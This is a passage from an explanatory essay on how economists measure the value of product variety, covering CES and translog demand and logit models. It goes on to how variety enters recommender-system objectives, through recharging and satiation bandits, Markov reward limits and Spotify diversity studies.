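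The shape of the curve should still matter, but the translog gain is half the CES gain only if both functions have the same elasticity at the actual price. If the estimated translog demand is less elastic, the gains will be closer. Melser also had to keep some parameters of the general translog function away from zero to prevent very large reservation prices. A curve with a very large reservation price can behave much like CES. Over a long period, losses from departing products offset gains from new ones. If the two nearly balance, every function gives a small net gain, so the functions differ little.

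How economists average their estimates of σ may matter even more. Melser calculated a separate σ from each product's change in price and sales between two periods. In about a third of cases, price and sales moved in the same direction, which gives a negative σ. He kept only the estimates above 1, about 60 percent of the total. The table shows how the choice of average affects the gain when new goods take 10 percent of spending and no existing goods disappear.

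| Average of the estimates Melser kept | σ | CES gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 105.3 | 0.1% |
| Geometric average | 8.7 | 1.4% |
| Weighted geometric average | 5.5 | 2.4% |

An ordinary average gives a lot of weight to a few very large estimates, so a geometric average is more sensible. But even the choice between the two geometric averages changes the measured gain by about 70 percent.

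### New imports and lower markups

In *Globalization, Markups, and US Welfare* (2017), Robert Feenstra and David Weinstein applied a symmetric translog function to American imports. Diewert and Feenstra report that the resulting gains from new imported varieties were about half those Broda and Weinstein found with a CES function.

Kroft, Laliberté and colleagues (2017) point out in *A New Empirical Method for Valuing Product Variety* that the total gains from trade were nevertheless similar. Under the translog function, shoppers become more sensitive to prices as varieties are added, so firms charge lower markups. Feenstra and Weinstein counted the benefit of these lower prices and subtracted the loss from American products that disappeared. Similar totals therefore don't show that the two functions imply the same value of variety.

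### The red bus and the blue bus

The logit model raises a different problem. If the same apple is sold under two labels, the model counts it as two chances of a good match.

The standard example is a town in which half of the commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half of the commuters should still drive. But the logit model treats the blue bus as a third option with its own random draw, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. That would mean a third of the drivers switch to the bus because some buses were repainted.

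In the model, commuters are also better off. If the scale of the random draws, μ, is worth £1, the average value of the best option rises by £(ln 3 − ln 2), or 41p a trip.

In 2005, Daniel Ackerberg and Marc Rysman proposed a correction that accounts for products crowding one another as their number grows. In a simple version, the modeller subtracts some fraction of μ × ln n from the appeal of each of n similar products (here, the bus colours).

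| Fraction subtracted | Commuters who drive | Commuters on each colour of bus | Gain per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 41p |
| Half | 41% | 29% | 19p |
| All | 50% | 25% | 0p |

We can tell which row is right by counting the people who still drive after the repainting. The correction works much like Benassy's extra factor, and both can be measured when people can choose an option outside the group.

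Amil Petrin's 2002 study of the minivan reduced the role of the random draws in another way, by adding survey data on the kinds of households that bought each type of vehicle. If large families buy minivans, the model can explain their choice by the need for seats instead of by an unusually high random draw. Petrin found that models without these data gave much larger estimates of the benefits, mainly because they relied heavily on the draws.

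Better data on buyers make the random draws less important, but any draws that remain still increase the measured gain when a clone is added. Ackerberg and Rysman's correction deals with clones more directly, but it requires data in which the number of products changes for reasons unrelated to demand.

### Local shops and online shops

Estimates of the gain from online shopping also depend on what researchers assume people could buy before. Suppose there are two towns of equal size, and everyone in the northern one wants snow boots while everyone in the southern one wants sandals. Each town's only shop has room for one product and stocks the one its town wants. When an online shop starts selling both, nobody gains, because everyone could already buy what they wanted. But a researcher who sees only national sales might assume that the two local shops stocked the same product, and conclude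 that half of all shoppers gained.

In *Product variety, across‐market demand heterogeneity, and the value of online retail*, Quan and Williams found that tastes differ substantially between local markets, and found evidence that local retailers respond to those differences. In their application, leaving out both facts overstated the gain from online variety by more than 75 percent.

Brynjolfsson, Chen and Gao (2022), in *Gains from Product Variety*, estimated that readers gained about 40 times as much from the added variety of books on China's largest digital platform as from lower prices. The number of titles had almost doubled, and most of the new books went to people with unusual tastes. Demand for these niche books was much less elastic than demand for popular ones, so the paper used a CES function with a separate elasticity for each group.

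A single σ can therefore overstate or understate the gain. The new juices in Chicago appeared to have more elastic demand than CES allowed, while the niche books had less elastic demand. But the books estimate uses a demand curve with no reservation price, an assumption that matters most when elasticities are low.

### Measuring the taste for variety separately from σ

With all of these functions, economists infer the value of variety from how people respond to prices. Kroft and colleagues instead measured how total demand for a group of products responds to the number of products in it. If shoppers value variety, adding products to the group should lead them to buy more from it and less of everything else.

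Their method compares price changes that leave a shop's product range alone with price differences that also affect it. Suppose that when a shop raises its prices by 2 percent and keeps the same range, its sales fall by 2 percent. Across shops, those with 2 percent higher prices stock 1 percent fewer products and sell 3 percent less. The smaller range accounts for the extra 1 percent fall in sales, and a 1 percent price rise would have the same effect. In this example, 1 percent more variety is therefore worth as much to shoppers as a 1 percent price cut.

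American grocery chains charge similar prices in all their shops, so Kroft and colleagues used a chain's prices in its other shops to find price differences that did not come from local demand. When these prices changed over time, the range of products in a shop stayed about the same, but between shops, price and range varied together. The researchers made a second estimate from differences in sales taxes and a third from the range in the chain's other shops.

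They estimate that one percent more variety is worth as much as a price cut of 0.7 to 1.2 percent. Under CES, this would require a σ between about 1.8 and 2.4. Melser's average σ for canned soup was 5.2, the lowest of his ten product groups. At that σ, one percent more variety is worth a price cut of only about 0.24 percent. These estimates therefore suggest that CES greatly understates the value of variety, whereas the translog results suggest that CES overstates it.

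Kroft and colleagues also make an assumption, because the response of total sales shows what variety is worth to people who are close to not buying but provides little evidence about keener buyers. They assume that a longer list of products raises everyone's willingness to pay by the same amount, and they show that many models of choice come close to satisfying this condition. If the keenest buyers already have a favourite and ignore the new products, however, the estimate is too high.

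Their use of prices in other places is also open to an objection like the one Bresnahan made to Hausman's cereal study. If a chain charges more and stocks fewer products where it expects customers to spend less, the comparison between shops will mix the effect of product range with differences in demand.

### What a separate parameter does to the gains from trade

Gouel and Jean (2021), in *Love of Variety and Gains from Trade*, put Benassy's separate taste for variety into a trade model with many countries and industries. Varying its strength commonly changed the estimated gains from trade by a factor of up to three, partly because firms also benefit from a wider choice of parts and materials. They could not narrow the range much because they knew of no reliable estimates of the taste for variety. Their model also needs the initial number of varieties from each country in each industry,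 which trade records do not usually show in a usable form.

Economists can also build a stronger taste for variety into a model without noticing. They often compare models in which all firms are equally productive with models in which only the more productive firms export, adjusting both so that trade responds equally to trade costs. Gouel and Jean point out that this adjustment gives consumers in the second kind of model a stronger taste for variety. Part of the extra gains usually found in such models may therefore come from this stronger taste, rather than from trade favouring productive firms.

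In *New trade models, elusive welfare gains*, Behrens, Kanemoto and Murata discuss a widely used formula for the gains from trade that leaves out the taste for variety. Its only inputs are the share of spending that goes to domestic goods and the trade elasticity, which measures how trade responds to trade costs. If that share falls from 100 to 90 percent and the elasticity is −5, the gain is ln 0.9/(−5), or 2.1 percent.

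But the formula contains a hidden assumption about the utility from each variety. Behrens, Kanemoto and Murata show that when the number of varieties changes, changing the scale of this utility can change the gain from trade without changing what anyone buys. This is the problem of the constant in √(1 + x), which added 1 to utility for every variety on sale even if nobody consumed it. *On measuring welfare changes when varieties are endogenous* shows that when the number of varieties changes, any given change in what people buy is consistent with infinitely many changes in welfare.

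Economists usually set the constant to zero, so that a product nobody buys adds nothing. This is reasonable for frozen juice but less obviously right for a library, whose members may be glad to have books they never borrow. Loan records would not show this benefit, but people's choices between libraries with different collections and membership fees might.

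## What optimizing systems do when variety is part of the objective

A recommender system picks songs, films or products for its users, and its designers have to give it an objective. Software that maximizes a utility function follows it much more closely than shoppers, who follow one loosely, if at all, so the software also produces any consequences of the function that its designers overlooked.

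The table shows what the objectives from the earlier sections lead to.

| Objective | Best plan | Effect of adding an option to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Constant sum | The favourite every time | None, unless the new option is better than the favourite |
| CES | The same mixture every day, with some of everything | The new option gets some time, however poor it is |
| Bounded taste for variety (translog) | A mixture that leaves out anything too expensive | Each addition brings a smaller gain, and the total gain has a limit |
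| Satiation and recovery | A cycle through the best few options, sometimes with rests | Little, unless the other options need longer to recover |
| Habit | Eventually the same option every time | None, unless the new option makes up for missing the old one |

CES does especially badly with long lists of options. Spotify had over 50 million songs when Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, and a CES objective would recommend a little of every one. To produce variety over time, an objective also has to account for past consumption.

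### Options that recharge

Computer scientists study repeated choices as bandit problems, named after slot machines. In each round, the software picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. The average rewards are unknown at first, so the software has to try each arm often enough to find the good ones without wasting too many rounds on the bad ones. In the standard problem the averages never change, so the best plan is to find the arm with the highest average and keep playing it.

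*Recharging Bandits* (2018), by Robert Kleinberg and Nicole Immorlica, introduced a version of the bandit problem in which an arm's expected reward rises with the time since its last use, and each further round of waiting adds no more than the one before. For example, swimming, reading and cooking might be worth 5, 4 and 3 when fully recovered, with each evening of waiting closing half of the remaining gap to full value.

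| Evenings since last time | Swimming | Reading | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 4.69 | 3.75 | 2.81 |

Software that picks the highest reward each evening will alternate between swimming and reading, for an average reward of 3.38. It will never choose cooking, because reading is worth 3.00 every second evening and cooking is always worth less. Repeating swim, read, swim, cook gives a higher average of 3.52.

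With many options, finding the best schedule is much harder. Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They begin with an easier problem that sets how often to use each option but ignores clashes in the timetable. In its solution, every option, with at most one exception, recurs at a fixed interval. In the example, the person would read every third evening, cook every fifth, and swim after gaps of two or three evenings, for an average payoff of 3.54. No real timetable can do this, because reading and cooking would clash every 15 evenings. But 3.54 is still an upper limit on what a real timetable can achieve, so repeating swim, read, swim, cook is within 1 percent of the best possible average.

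Kleinberg and Immorlica proved that their method can come as close as desired to the best long-run average, but Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021), in *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*, point out that the computing time grows extremely fast as the permitted gap shrinks. The method also assumes diminishing returns to waiting, which rules out a film that people don't want to see again for a year and then enjoy as much as ever. For rewards that recover in any pattern, Simchi-Levi and colleagues guaranteed a quarter of the best average when the software picks one option per round, and Papadigenopoulos and colleagues raised this to 63 percent. These are worst-case guarantees, so typical results could be much better.

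If the software has to learn the rewards as it goes, researchers measure its regret, the total reward it loses compared with a schedule made with full knowledge. In Kleinberg and Immorlica's method, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds cuts the average loss per round by about half.

### Options that people tire of

In the recharging model, only the time since the last use matters. Ten swims in a row followed by an evening off leave a person as keen to swim as one swim followed by an evening off. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let satiation build up instead. Leaving out random variation, their rules for each arm are

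satiation now = γ × (satiation in the last round + 1 if the software used the arm then), and

reward = b − λ × satiation now.

Here b is the reward without satiation, γ is the fraction of satiation that remains from one round to the next, and λ is how much satiation reduces enjoyment. The first rule is McAlister's formula for stocks of sweetness and caffeine, with each use adding one unit. If b is 5, γ is 0.5 and λ is 1, swimming after an evening off is worth 4.75 if the person swam once before the break, but about 4.5 if they swam many evenings in a row.

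Liu and colleagues proved that if all the arms have the same b, γ and λ, the best plan is to cycle through them. Software that picks the highest reward each round does this even without an estimate of how quickly people tire. When the arms differ, it can do worse than the best plan. If reading has a b of 4 and the same γ and λ as swimming, such software recommends swimming every evening, because the reward from swimming never falls as low as 4. The average reward approaches 4, while repeating swim, swim, read averages 4.24.

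Planning only part of the way ahead seems to work well. In a simulation with five arms, the best plan for 30 rounds took 1,610 seconds to compute. Plans with a lookahead of 1 to 15 rounds each took under two seconds and earned nearly as much.

The learning method is less convincing for real listeners. To measure how quickly satiation builds up, the software first plays each song many times in a row, which would be about 20 times with five songs and 1,000 rounds. The model assumes the listener then recovers at a steady rate. But in the experiment with song choruses, people who had heard a chorus 20 times in a row had hardly recovered three weeks later. Liu and colleagues tested their method only on simulated rewards.

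Their model also assumes that satiation builds up separately for each arm. It therefore cannot represent their example of a diner who is sick of one pizzeria and would probably avoid another one too. This leaves it with the relabelling problem, since software using this objective could alternate between two recordings of the same song. They also left habits, such as brand loyalty, for later work.

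### Goals that a reward cannot express

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This is usually a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, called the state, and on what the software does in it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which goals such rewards can express.

Suppose the software plans two evenings, and the state is which evening it is. The goal is to swim once and read once, in either order. A Markov reward values each evening separately, so it can't make both varied plans better than both repetitive ones, just as time-separable preferences couldn't describe the man who alternates between swimming and reading. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the software has two actions and should take a different one in each of two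 states. They also give the example of a robot on a grid that may go in any direction but must then keep going the same way.

A Markov reward can still produce a fixed timetable. For example, a designer could reward swimming on the first evening and reading on the second. But she can't use a Markov reward to require variety while leaving the order open.

Hedging can create the same problem. The woman in the earlier example will want one yoghurt flavour for three weeks, either A (with probability 0.6) or B, and she values the weeks at the square root of the number of purchases that match it. On average, A-A-B and A-B-A are each worth 1.25 to her, A-A-A is worth 1.04 and A-B-B is worth 1.17. If separate weekly rewards made A-B-A better than A-A-A, the second week's reward would have to be higher for B than for A. That would also make A-B-B better than A-A-B, but she values it less. *On the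 Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks that involve attitudes to risk and tasks with several objectives.

Abel and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that quickly determines whether any Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, finds one. They applied it to randomly chosen sets of acceptable behaviours in small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and they failed more often when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. This suggests that designers who would accept many different plans face the problem more often, although Abel and colleagues warn that the trend may be specific to their environments.

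The usual remedy is to include some history in the state. If the state includes last night's activity, a reward of 1 for doing something different is enough for the two-evening goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise explains that the 2021 results apply to rewards that use the same states as the original environment.

A person who chooses one of three activities each evening could have any of about 206 trillion histories after 30 evenings, and Abel and colleagues doubted that software could learn from rewards based on arbitrary histories. Liu and colleagues' software needs only two numbers for each activity, the time since the person last did it and how satiated they were then.

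The kind of variety the software produces depends on how the designer summarizes past activities in the state. If the state contains only last night's activity and the reward is for changing it, alternating between swimming and reading forever earns as much as a long rotation of activities. To get a longer rotation, the designer has to include more of the past in the state.

### A list for someone who will watch one film

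Recommenders usually offer a list and leave the final choice to the user, and a varied list can be best even for a person with no taste for variety. Designers often add diversity to an objective separately because it seems to conflict with accuracy (recommending what a user is most likely to want). Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, argue that the conflict arises because standard measures of accuracy ignore that people use only a small part of the list.

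Suppose a viewer wants comedy with probability 0.6 and drama otherwise, and a film in the genre she wants appeals to her half the time. A service shows her three films, and she will watch at most one.

| List | Average number of appealing films | Chance that at least one appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Three comedies | 0.9 | 53% |
| Two comedies and a drama | 0.8 | 65% |
| One comedy and two dramas | 0.7 | 60% |
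| Three dramas | 0.6 | 35% |

A service that maximizes the average number of appealing films shows the viewer three comedies. But she has no use for a second or third appealing film, so the list with two comedies and a drama serves her better. In Peng and colleagues' model too, objectives lead to diverse lists if they account for this limit and to uniform lists if they ignore it.

Variety here is a hedge, and it doesn't require the viewer to watch different kinds of film from one night to the next. The model does not show how much real viewers gain from diverse lists.

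### Podcasts and music on Spotify

In spring 2019, Spotify ran a two-week experiment on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*). Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts in the app. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based mainly on each person's music listening. The other group saw the podcasts that were most popular with people of the same age, gender and country. Both methods were designed only to increase podcast listening.

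| Measure | Difference with personalized recommendations |
|---|---|
| Podcasts streamed per person | +28.9% |
| Variety within one listener's podcasts | −11.5% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% |

Each listener heard a narrower range of podcast categories, but listeners differed more from one another. Neiman and Vavra found a similar pattern in groceries, where households concentrated their spending on favourites that increasingly differed from one household to another.

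The evidence that personalization narrowed what people listened to is weaker than the evidence that it increased listening. Personalization brought in many new listeners, so the listeners in the two groups were not directly comparable. Holtz and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating the effect on people who would have listened either way, and still found that variety fell.

Another problem is the measure, entropy across 13 categories. A listener who streams only one podcast scores zero if it has one category tag and 0.69 if it has two. People who listened only because of the personalized shelf streamed about one and a half podcasts each, so some of the measured variety probably came from podcasts with several tags. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how much of the fall in entropy came from people choosing podcasts with fewer tags.

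The study also compares one recommender with another, rather than with no recommendations. The baseline shows the same popular podcasts to everyone in a demographic group, which naturally makes their listening more alike. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment that found roughly the opposite pattern, in which recommendations left individual variety the same or raised it but made total sales less diverse. They attribute the contrast to differences in the algorithms, settings and measures.

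Streams from outside the home page, such as from search, also rose, by 10.5 percent, and became slightly less varied for each listener. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may change people's preferences. But the same pattern would appear if people found a podcast on the home page shelf and later searched for the next episode.

Anderson and colleagues analyzed about 70 billion song plays by more than 100 million Spotify listeners in July 2019. They placed each song in an abstract space, close to songs that people often put in the same playlists, and measured how widely each person's songs were spread. By this measure, two Beatles songs are less varied than a funk song and a Gregorian chant, although a count would be the same for both pairs.

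On Spotify, people's listening was typically much more varied when they chose the music themselves than when algorithms chose it. People whose listening became more varied over time tended to move away from algorithmic recommendations. These are associations, so the algorithms may not have caused the difference. People who let the service choose may want background music that sounds much the same.

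Other work on music suggests that the effect depends on what is compared and on the listener. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted Spotify listened to a larger set of music and that, after adjustment for this increase, their listening became less alike. *Follow the guides* (2021) reports that recommendations from algorithms and from human editors can have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of user.

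### What people valued

None of these figures measures how much listeners valued variety. A stream counts the same whether the person loved the podcast or regretted starting it. Recommender systems usually learn from such records, and Liu and colleagues note that the records also depend on what the system showed. If a service has only shown a viewer comedies, her clicks provide no direct evidence of how much she would enjoy a drama.

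Retention may seem closer to what people value, since they can leave a service they dislike. Anderson and colleagues found that among Spotify users who played equally many songs, those with varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave and up to 35 points more likely to become paying subscribers. But people who care a lot about music may both explore more of it and keep their subscriptions, in which case giving other users a wider range of songs would not make them stay.

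Anderson and colleagues found in a randomized experiment that recommending songs close to a person's usual taste worked well in the short term for everyone, and much better for people with narrow tastes. The experiment did not test whether more variety makes people stay.

A music service could ask listeners how satisfied they are, but their answers may depend on when it asks. In Ratner and colleagues' experiments, people enjoyed the more varied song sequences less while listening but rated them higher afterwards. Software trained on ratings given after each song might therefore learn to provide less variety than software trained on ratings of a whole week's listening.

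The objective must also assign a value to recommending nothing. Liu and colleagues suggest treating this as an extra arm with a reward of zero. If the reward counts streams, the software will recommend an evening off only when it predicts that extra streaming later will make up for the streams lost. An evening with friends is usually worth more than zero to the listener, but the service has no record of it.
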